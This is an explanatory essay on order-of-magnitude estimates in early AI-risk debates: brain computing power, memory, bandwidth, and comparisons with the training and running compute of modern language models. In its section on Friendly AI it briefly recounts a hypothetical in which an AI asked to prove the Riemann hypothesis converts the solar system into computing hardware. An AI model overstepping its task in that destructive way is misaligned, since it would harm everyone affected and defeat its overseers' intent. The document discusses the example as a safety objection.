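# Back-of-envelope arithmetic in early debates about AI risk

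## Estimating by orders of magnitude, and where early AI risk was debated

From the early 1990s to about 2012, a loose community of programmers, philosophers and economists argued on mailing lists and blogs about whether people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and whether it would be safe. They had no such machine to examine, so they estimated how many operations the brain carries out in a second, how much it remembers, how long a program would have to be to do the same work, and how much information a definition of good behaviour would contain. They used these figures to argue about how soon superhuman AI could arrive, how much it would cost, and how hard it would be to make safe. A few makers of large AI models now publish enough numbers to check the old arithmetic.

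### What a Fermi estimate is

A Fermi estimate is a rough figure reached by multiplying a few guessed factors, and it is meant to be right to within a power of ten or so. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was fond of such calculations. For example, one can estimate the number of dentists in an American city of a million people. If each resident goes once a year, that makes a million visits. A dentist who sees ten patients a day, 200 days a year, handles 2,000 visits, so the city needs about 500 dentists. The United States has roughly 60 dentists for every 100,000 people, so the true figure is near 600. Getting that close is partly luck, and an answer of 200 or 2,000 would still have counted as a success.

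People making back-of-envelope estimates count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They write large numbers as powers of ten, so 10¹² is a 1 followed by twelve zeros, or a trillion, and 10¹³ is one order of magnitude more. Errors in the separate numbers they multiply may cancel or compound.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and one of the most prolific writers in these debates, took this approach in *Human-level software crossover date*, a message to a mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2001). He counted the parts of the brain's cortex in more than one way and accepted the slightly different results as "close enough for Fermi numbers". He then guessed how much genetic data specifies the brain, and kept his figure because neither ten times more nor ten times less seemed likely.

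### Four things to do with the number

An estimate of the brain's computing power can serve as an upper bound on how much a machine needs to be as intelligent as a person. Whatever computation a brain performs is enough for human-level intelligence, provided somebody knows how to arrange it. The bound is fairly safe because it still holds if the estimate is too high, and can fail only if the estimate is too low.

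The same figure can also be presented as a requirement, which is a much stronger claim because it means that anything less will fail. The brain's example alone cannot support that claim. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers with a tiny fraction of the machinery a person uses, and a better design might do the same for thinking in general. It is easy to slide from the bound to the requirement without noticing, because the number stays the same. In his 2001 message, Yudkowsky converted the anatomy of the cortex into a "requirement" for matching the brain's software, but a paragraph later he withdrew most of that claim, writing that the software an AI needs is not even vaguely analogous to the brain's.

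Arguments for feasibility compare the amount needed with the amount available, and they can tolerate errors smaller than the margin between the two. If a city needs 500 dentists and 5,000 are looking for work, an error of a factor of three doesn't change the conclusion. The usual weakness of these arguments is that they leave out a relevant quantity. For example, if a computer is as fast as a brain, hardware is no obstacle, but people may still be unable to write the program.

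Finally, a writer can turn the number into a date by dividing the gap between need and supply by a rate of growth. The community called the year when computers would match the brain a crossover date, and Yudkowsky offered his message as a contribution to the "Moravecian quest" for such dates, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the crossover by only five years. But a date, unlike a bound, requires assuming that growth will continue and that hardware is the limiting factor.

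### The lists, the blogs and the institute

Early debate about AI risk took place mainly on the Extropians mailing list. Its members in the 1990s expected technology to lift the limits on human lifespan and intelligence, and enjoyed arguing over how. Yudkowsky later started SL4, a list for those who already took such prospects for granted and wanted to discuss the details. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about the future is. In 2006 discussion began to move to Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote, and in 2009 to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of it and is still active.

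The discussion gained an organisation in July 2000, when Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its goal was the "Singularity", meaning the creation of an intelligence greater than human. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out how to get there with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it passes the human level. Yudkowsky wanted one by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He said these were deadlines, and did not present either year as the most likely. He thought that nanotechnology might destroy humanity if AI did not arrive first.

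The builders of a seed AI, a program that can improve itself, need to estimate only the hardware and code required for the starting point, not for the finished mind. That estimate was a matter of judgement, and it changed quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* at first called for an open-source effort and a whole industry, arguing that a mind is too complex for any one project with realistic funding. After the Institute was created, Yudkowsky added a note replacing this with a single private research team. He credited a better understanding of seed AI, which might make the job possible with fewer resources, though he had built nothing in the meantime that could have settled the question.

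Friendly AI was the Institute's name for the safety side of the project. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI systems that are advanced enough to make plans in the real world and that benefit people without harming them. The definition covers behaviour and leaves the internal design open. It also covers every later stage of a system that may improve itself far past the human level, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

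Yudkowsky discussed a standard objection in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof. Everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is the wrong outcome. He took that as evidence of how much "internal cognitive complexity" people use when they judge whether an act is friendly, and he hoped that an AI could come to understand all of it. The obvious next question for this community was how many bits that complexity amounts to.

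### Why they reached for arithmetic

People in the early debates about AI risk relied on rough estimates mainly because they had almost nothing to test. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that nobody had built a better seed AI, or a better AI of any kind, than Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at designing circuits and playing games. Its source code was not available, and Yudkowsky wrote that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if it were. A Fermi estimate needed no program. Its inputs were facts from neuroscience textbooks, genetics and chip makers' price lists, and anyone on a mailing list could dispute one factor and quickly reply with a new calculation.

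Yudkowsky also used arithmetic to explain the failures of earlier AI. He argued that the field's founders had worked on computers weaker than a modern pocket calculator, and had therefore adopted theories of the mind that implied AI could succeed on such machines. If those computers were too weak by many orders of magnitude, decades of failure were weak evidence of what more powerful ones might do.

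Estimating by orders of magnitude attracted even people who doubted one application of it, since the alternative was to argue about minds without any numbers. Yudkowsky, for example, opened his 2001 message by saying that AI and human architectures differ so radically that comparing their hardware is of little use, and that software would be the limiting factor, but he then went on to estimate the software.

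### Units, old and new

Writers of the 1990s mostly measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. People who train AI models count FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP seldom matters in a Fermi estimate. The difference between a speed and a total matters much more. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, like kilometres per hour, and FLOP is an amount of work done, like kilometres.

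A bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte. The early debaters used bits to measure the brain's memory, the length of a program and the information in a set of goals. These quantities can differ enormously for the same system, because a short program can fill a large memory.

Estimates about today's language models also involve parameters and tokens, two quantities the early writers had little reason to count. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set during training. Tokens are the word-pieces a model reads and writes, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

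The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. A model's score at this stage measures how well it compresses the information in text, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on both stages, before anyone uses the model. Running compute is the speed, in FLOP/s, that the finished model needs to do its work.

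Early estimates of "the computing power needed for AI" nearly always refer to the power needed to run an AI rather than to train it. A seed AI as conceived in 2000 would not have needed much computing power for training, because Yudkowsky expected programmers to create it through "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding".

### A model to compare with

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a convenient yardstick because its makers published the necessary counts. It was also a strong model for its time, ranked first among open models and fifth overall that month by users of a public comparison site. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, some of them machine-made rewordings of existing text. The model consists largely of 384 blocks of parameters called "experts". For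 each token it uses eight chosen experts and another that is always on, so only about 32 billion parameters are active at a time.

Two short formulas turn these counts into compute. To process one token, the model multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That is two FLOP, so running costs about 2 × active parameters per token. In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total comes to 6 × active parameters × tokens:

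6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Quantity | Kimi K2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 10¹² | published |
| Active parameters | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | published |
| Training tokens | 1.55 × 10¹³ | published |
| Training compute | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
| Running compute per token | about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2 × active parameters |
| Running compute at ten tokens a second | about 6.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | per-token figure × 10 |

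At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, one copy of the model would have to run for almost 150,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. An estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind can therefore be quite accurate and still give no idea of how much computation it takes to train one.

Both formulas underestimate compute. The training formula leaves out reinforcement learning. The running formula works well for short texts, but it leaves out most of the computation used to look back over earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. The Kimi Team found that doubling the number of "attention heads", the components that do the looking back, would raise running compute by 83 percent on a text of 128,000 tokens. Those components must then account for about five-sixths of the compute at that length, so the actual compute per token is roughly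 six times the formula's estimate.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 successor to Kimi K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Both figures are about three times those of Kimi K2. This difference of half an order of magnitude is too small to change the verdict on most of the old estimates.

The strongest closed models are harder to place, because their developers do not publish these counts. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 170 times the figure for Kimi K2. There may be larger runs, since Hannah Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) shows that outsiders lack even a crude estimate for almost all the leading models of the past year. Epoch AI also finds that training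 compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong. A commenter in the thread pointed out that the largest models could still have used more.

Modern compute figures are often Fermi estimates themselves. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's design and data, as above. When it can't, it works from the chips and the training time, or guesses from the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists Epoch's margins of error, which range from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative estimates.

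## How much computing the brain does

Hans Moravec started estimating the brain's speed because of a problem with robot vision. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of pictures, but the laboratory's machine was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec suspected that it needed faster hardware, and tried to work out how much faster.

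In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. AI laboratories then had machines of about 1 MIPS, or 10⁶ instructions per second, so the shortfall was a factor of a million. Colleagues thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the shortfall at between a hundred thousand and a million. Most later estimates of the brain's speed were higher.

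### The retina as a yardstick

Counting switches can mislead, because a brain and a computer may need very different numbers of them to get the same result. In the 1980s Moravec therefore looked for a part of the nervous system whose output an existing program could reproduce. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides detecting light, the retina picks out edges and movements in the image and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve. Robot-vision programs did much the same, and he could count their instructions.

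*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the best-known version of the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying the signal for one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

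The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

The first line is solid for a Fermi estimate, because anatomists had counted the fibres and programmers could count the instructions. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) changes the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred", which makes little difference. Nearly all the risk of error is in the second line, which Moravec called, in the same article, a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. The ratio of sizes could be off by a factor of three, since the retina he described, less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, could be as much as a thirty-thousandth of the brain. The bigger assumption is that a cubic millimetre of tissue involved in planning a journey does about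 as much useful computation as one that finds edges.

Moravec's estimate also depended on how he scaled up from the retina to the brain, a choice that could change the answer by two orders of magnitude. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he multiplied the retina's billion operations by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, and got 10¹³. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expressed this as ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, each about equal to one retina. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the total rose to 10¹⁴ even though his figure for the retina had not changed. His earlier neuron ratio was also generous. The counts he gave in 1998 were 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would bring the total back to the 10¹²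 of the 1970s.

Moravec defended his use of volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), a set of exchanges that the journal published alongside the article. Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, had objected that tissues with such different structures can't be compared by volume, and that by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. Sandberg concluded that the estimate of 10¹⁴ was too low, but his correction would lower it to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Moravec replied that two small neurons take about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have gotten the most computation from each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells.

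He conceded that the retina is atypical, and did not know whether 10¹⁴ was too high or too low for the whole brain. The retina must be thin enough to be transparent, so it may be packed unusually densely, which would make the estimate too high. But evolution was less constrained in the rest of the brain, where transparency doesn't matter, and may have produced better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

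Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought that tiny protein tubes inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the output of the whole retina, and that a 1,000-MIPS program can produce much the same output whatever happens inside the cells. Computation inside the cells would raise the estimate only if the retina also produced results that nobody had noticed.

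### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec's one piece of outside evidence came from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess, so he took the close match as support for his estimate.

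Deep Blue's performance is weak support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because he had no separate reason to expect a ratio of 1/30, and 1/3 or 1/1,000 would have sounded about as plausible. How much computing championship chess takes also depends on the program. An ordinary phone now plays better than Deep Blue did, with far less computing power, but that doesn't suggest that Kasparov's brain was slower than Moravec thought. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano remarked that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess much better than a person. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, found this believable, since a superhuman chess network can have fewer than 50 million parameters and a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between neurons.

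### Counting signals

Other writers multiplied up from the synapses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998):

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second, in effect treating each bit as one operation. He wrote that the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower.

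In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used fewer connections and a faster rate. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he called "conservatively high".

Sandberg's own estimate, in the commentary on Moravec, started from groups of about 100 neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He assumed about 10⁸ such groups, with one in a hundred of the possible links between them present, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second. He had rounded down the number of groups. Thirty billion neurons in groups of 100 make 3 × 10⁸ groups, and because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of groups, keeping the 3 would have made the estimate nine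 times as large.

Moravec objected to this approach because a brain may use a great many signals to reach a modest result. He thought it was "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

### Doing the job and copying the parts

Moravec and Bostrom differed by a factor of 1,000 largely because they were estimating different things. Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the brain's job. His figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows 1,000 for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since one can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs, each producing the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ is the computing needed to copy the brain part by part. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a copy has to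 repeat all of that redundant activity.

In December 2025, Byrnes illustrated the difference with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, people could play its games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that imitated the console well enough. A programmer who later set out to reproduce the console perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz machine, a thousand times faster than the original. Simulating every transistor takes much more computing power. In 2011, the fastest computers still could not do that at full speed for Pong, a game from 1972.

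Kurzweil eventually gave a separate figure for each question. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he kept about 10¹⁶ to reproduce what each region of the brain does. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for a simulation that follows the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection, and arrived at 10¹⁹.

Bostrom suspected that AI developers might need the larger amount of computing at first. He thought they would learn to simulate single neurons, and might be able to replace groups of a thousand with something that takes less computing only after they had a working artificial brain to study. Developers of language models skipped brain simulation and instead trained networks of very simple units on text.

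### Carlsmith's review

The most thorough later estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The "functional" method develops Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, and the "mechanistic" method develops Bostrom's approach of counting signals. The third method calculates the maximum number of operations that the brain's energy supply could support under the laws of physics. The fourth bases its estimate on how much information the brain's parts pass to one another.

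For the mechanistic method, Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range that includes both Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and unlikely (less than 10 percent) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

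His firing rates also show that the earlier counts of signals assumed rates that were too high. Bostrom and Sandberg assumed 100 signals a second, and Kurzweil assumed 200. At one signal a second, Bostrom's figure falls from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, Kurzweil's from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴, and Sandberg's from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's and Sandberg's figures then agree with the retina method. So the gap between Moravec and the others came partly from the difference between doing the brain's job and copying its parts, and partly from greatly overestimated firing rates. The earlier agreement between Kurzweil and Sandberg on about 10¹⁶ was also poor evidence for that number, since both had used much the same wrong rate.

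The number of FLOP per signal remains uncertain, since it depends on how closely the program copies the brain. Byrnes would set it at 1 because he thinks much of what a synapse contributes may be simple logic. He would also divide the total by a large factor, perhaps 100, on the assumption that programmers who understand the brain's methods can write them efficiently for a chip, though he admitted that he gave no justification for this number. He considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. In January 2023, when he first published the essay, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running an AI on a par with humans. The gap between that estimate and his bound is about as large as the gap between Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates 25 years earlier.

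### Getting data to the processor

All these figures are for arithmetic, but a processor can't do arithmetic on numbers that haven't reached it. In April 2001 Jimmy Wales, who had launched Wikipedia three months earlier, asked on the SL4 mailing list how much memory bandwidth the brain has, meaning how fast it can retrieve what it has stored, and whether a faster processor could make up for low bandwidth.

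James Rogers, another member, answered that it could not. In *Re: Human-level CPU power crossover date*, Rogers (2001) described a processor that can carry out ten operations a second but receives data for only three, so it runs at three. If engineers triple its speed to thirty and raise the supply to four, it runs at four, and he thought that was roughly what chip makers were doing. He estimated that memory bandwidth had grown at about a tenth of the rate of processor speed since the late 1980s. He worried even more about latency, the wait between asking for data and getting it, which had become worse and which he called the "real killer".

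The next day, in *Re: ARTICLE: Memory bandwidth* (Rogers, 2001), he supported this with tests of two Intel chips, one with nearly twice the clock speed of the other. The newer chip was much better when the data fitted into the small, fast memory beside the processor. When the data did not fit, both chips had to wait for memory and the extra clock speed made no difference. Rogers argued that an AI would presumably work through vast amounts of data, so clock speed would not matter. Robert Bradbury raised the same concern outside SL4, on the Extropians list that August. He called the link between processor and memory "the big problem" and said that nobody had realised it a decade before. Leitl (2001) replied, in a message about IBM's Blue Gene computer, that users had understood it early and only the vendors had not.

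Rogers was right about a language model with a single user. To produce one token, Kimi K2 has to fetch all 32 billion of its active parameters from memory. At one byte per parameter and 50 tokens per second, it has to fetch 1.6 × 10¹² bytes per second. According to figures Byrnes quotes, a leading chip of 2022 could do about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes. One user would therefore need the memory bandwidth of about 1.6 such chips, but less than 1 percent of their arithmetic capacity.

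Companies get around this by serving many users together. The chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token. Each byte fetched allows two operations per user, and the chip can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so about 500 users would keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. Kimi K2 needs more, because each token passes through only 8 of its 384 experts. Giving every expert 500 tokens takes 48 times as many users, or about 24,000. Large services can manage this. But the chip still has to read the stored record of each user's conversation separately.

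Latency has turned out to be less of a problem than Rogers feared. A chip running a language model reads the parameters in a largely predictable order, so it can request them before it needs them. Rogers also expected massively parallel computers to do badly on problems that need a lot of shared data. Developers now train language models on many thousands of chips at once, though they have to spend heavily on connecting the chips.

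Rogers gave no figure for the brain's bandwidth, but Carlsmith's factors imply one. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second, and each uses about a byte stored in the synapse, the brain accesses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second, which is 10 to 1,000 times what the 2022 chip could fetch. The brain doesn't have to fetch data from a separate memory, because the synapse that stores the information also does the calculation.

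*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the research group AI Impacts, treats communication as the best measure of the brain's performance. The group started from a benchmark of how many links in a network a computer can follow in a second, and converted the brain's score into 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. *Brain performance in TEPS* argued that the long fibres connecting neurons make up a substantial part of the brain's mass, and that so much of the brain would probably not have evolved for communication if communication were not valuable. Byrnes disagrees that bandwidth will hold AI back. He thinks a person's knowledge would fit in a memory small enough for a single chip to read in full several times a second, and that people use very little of that knowledge in any one thought. Kimi K2's design also takes advantage of needing only a little knowledge at a time, and reads only about 3 percent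 of its parameters for each token.

### The old figures and a trained model

Kimi K2 needs about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s to run at 50 tokens a second. By coincidence, that is almost exactly Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. The table compares the model with the main estimates of the brain's speed. It counts thirty years as 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform 10²³ operations in that time. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 as the figure for the largest training run.

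| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Kimi K2's running speed as a share of the brain's | Kimi K2's training, in 30-year brain lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in 30-year brain lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10¹² | 3 times | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 1/3 | 300 | 50,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1/30 | 30 | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | 1/300 | 3 | 500 |
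| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/6,000 | 1/7 | 25 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | 1/30,000 | 1/30 | 5 |

Every estimate since 1988 is higher than what the model needs to run. On a very long text, looking back over earlier material means each token takes about six times as much computation, but the model still needs only about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is below Moravec's 10¹⁴. Its larger successor, Kimi K3, needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s on short texts.

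Fifty tokens a second is also a generous speed. It is more than 2,000 words a minute, about 15 times as fast as people talk. To keep pace with a speaker, Kimi K2 needs only about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or 1/500 of Moravec's figure. But many newer models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and they need a high speed to think as quickly as a person.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Moravec's figure covers the whole brain, including the parts that see, keep a person upright and move the hands. Kimi K2 only reads and writes text, so it should be compared with only part of the brain. Rogers guessed in 2001 that raw intelligence takes up a small fraction of the brain, because many people function well with large sections of their brains missing. Byrnes suggests about a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of knowledge a language model has. A tenth of Moravec's 10¹⁴ is 10¹³, which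 is only three times what Kimi K2 uses, and Fermi estimates are too rough to distinguish numbers that close.

Byrnes used the same fraction to estimate the computation in a single thought. A thought that takes about 0.3 seconds and occupies a tenth of a brain running at 10¹⁴ operations per second uses 3 × 10¹² operations. Kimi K2 could write nearly 50 tokens, or about 35 words, with the same number of operations. Some thoughts are worth more than 35 words from a language model and some less, but it would be hard to argue from this that either system is a thousand times more efficient than the other.

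The model's abilities are also uneven, and no single speed can represent "human level" if different skills need very different amounts of computing. Moravec recognized this, and pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded by rising computer power. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, was already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He reasoned that evolution had worked on the peak skills for hundreds of millions of years, while people are so bad at arithmetic that even a weak computer can beat them. Language models fit this picture in part. They can prove theorems and write software, while a text model can't pick up a cup. But they can also hold fluent conversations, which he would have expected much later.

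The comparison shows only that 10¹⁴ operations per second was too high a requirement for work done in text, because Kimi K2 can do a great deal of that work with less. The figure may still be an upper bound for everything a person does, but Kimi K2 cannot confirm that. A machine that also had to see and move as well as a person might need that much computing or more.

### What thirty years of learning costs

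The comparison is very different for training. If Moravec was right about the brain, training Kimi K2 took as much computation as 30 people's brains do in their first 30 years, and training Grok 4 took as much as 5,000 people's. By Kurzweil's or Bostrom's estimate, training Kimi K2 took less computation than one brain does in those 30 years, but training Grok 4 took more by every estimate in the table.

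Moravec expected factories to train robot minds on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, and then to copy the result into all the robots. He was right that minds would be trained on more powerful machines and then copied, but he underestimated the ratio. If Kimi K2's training lasted four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, the computers averaged 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times what one copy needs to generate 50 tokens a second.

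Byrnes compared the computation used in training with the computation used in a year's work. Bringing up a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as the engineer then uses in a year on the job. For Kimi K2, the ratio is about 30,000. One explanation for the difference, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that a human-sized brain could keep benefiting from learning for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that, so such a long education would have had no evolutionary advantage. Byrnes accepts some of this but puts more weight on the possibility that the brain learns in a different way.

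It is also unclear what to count as the brain's training. A child is born with a nervous system that evolution has already shaped, while Kimi K2's parameters started out as random numbers. Moravec guessed that evolution had needed no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" to produce human intelligence. He rated a housefly's brain at 100 MIPS. If evolution needed all 10¹⁸ experiments, and each was only a month of a housefly's life, the total would be about 3 × 10³² operations, some 500,000 times as many as Grok 4's training used. But evolution also produced the brains of the engineers who designed these models, so anyone who counts its computation toward the child's training should probably count some of it toward the model's.

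## How much memory and text a human-level machine needs

Alan Turing (1950) thought that computers needed more storage and, above all, the right program to hold a conversation. He did not think they had to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. His test was the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

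He gave his reasons briefly. Estimates of the brain's storage then ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end, and guessed that most of it holds visual impressions and only a very small fraction serves the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For scale, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. He also worked out how long people would take to fill that much storage by hand. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years:

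60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

Turing preferred to write a much shorter program that could learn as a child does, and then teach it. Most of the 10⁹ bits of memory would hold what it had learned.

### What people remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, reached the same figure from experiments on memory. He treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out. Ralph Merkle described the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), written for a nanotechnology newsletter. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would raise their scores. To allow for good guesses, he often compared these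 scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

Landauer estimated that people store about two bits a second in memory, whatever the material. A person of 70 has been awake for about 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds and would have stored about 3 × 10⁹ bits if they forgot nothing. Landauer's final estimate was on the order of 10⁹ bits.

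The conversion into bits needs an assumption about how people store information. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain that Landauer imagined each picture filed under a random code. He calculated how long the codes must be for people to recognise as many pictures as they do, and got 10 to 14 bits per picture. Two later experiments by other researchers gave results in the same range. He also estimated how many words Stanford students knew, and assigned 30 to 50 bits to each word. His methods all gave totals of about 10⁹ bits, though another researcher's detailed critique challenged the estimate and he replied in print. He did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

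Mollica and Piantadosi made their own Fermi estimate of how much information a person stores in knowing a language. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, with 300 bits for the meaning of each, which makes 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add about 400,000 bits, and grammar only about 700. Their total is 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. At Landauer's rate, a person would need to learn for only about 16 minutes a day to acquire this by age 18. If both estimates are right, a language takes up about 1 percent of what a person remembers.

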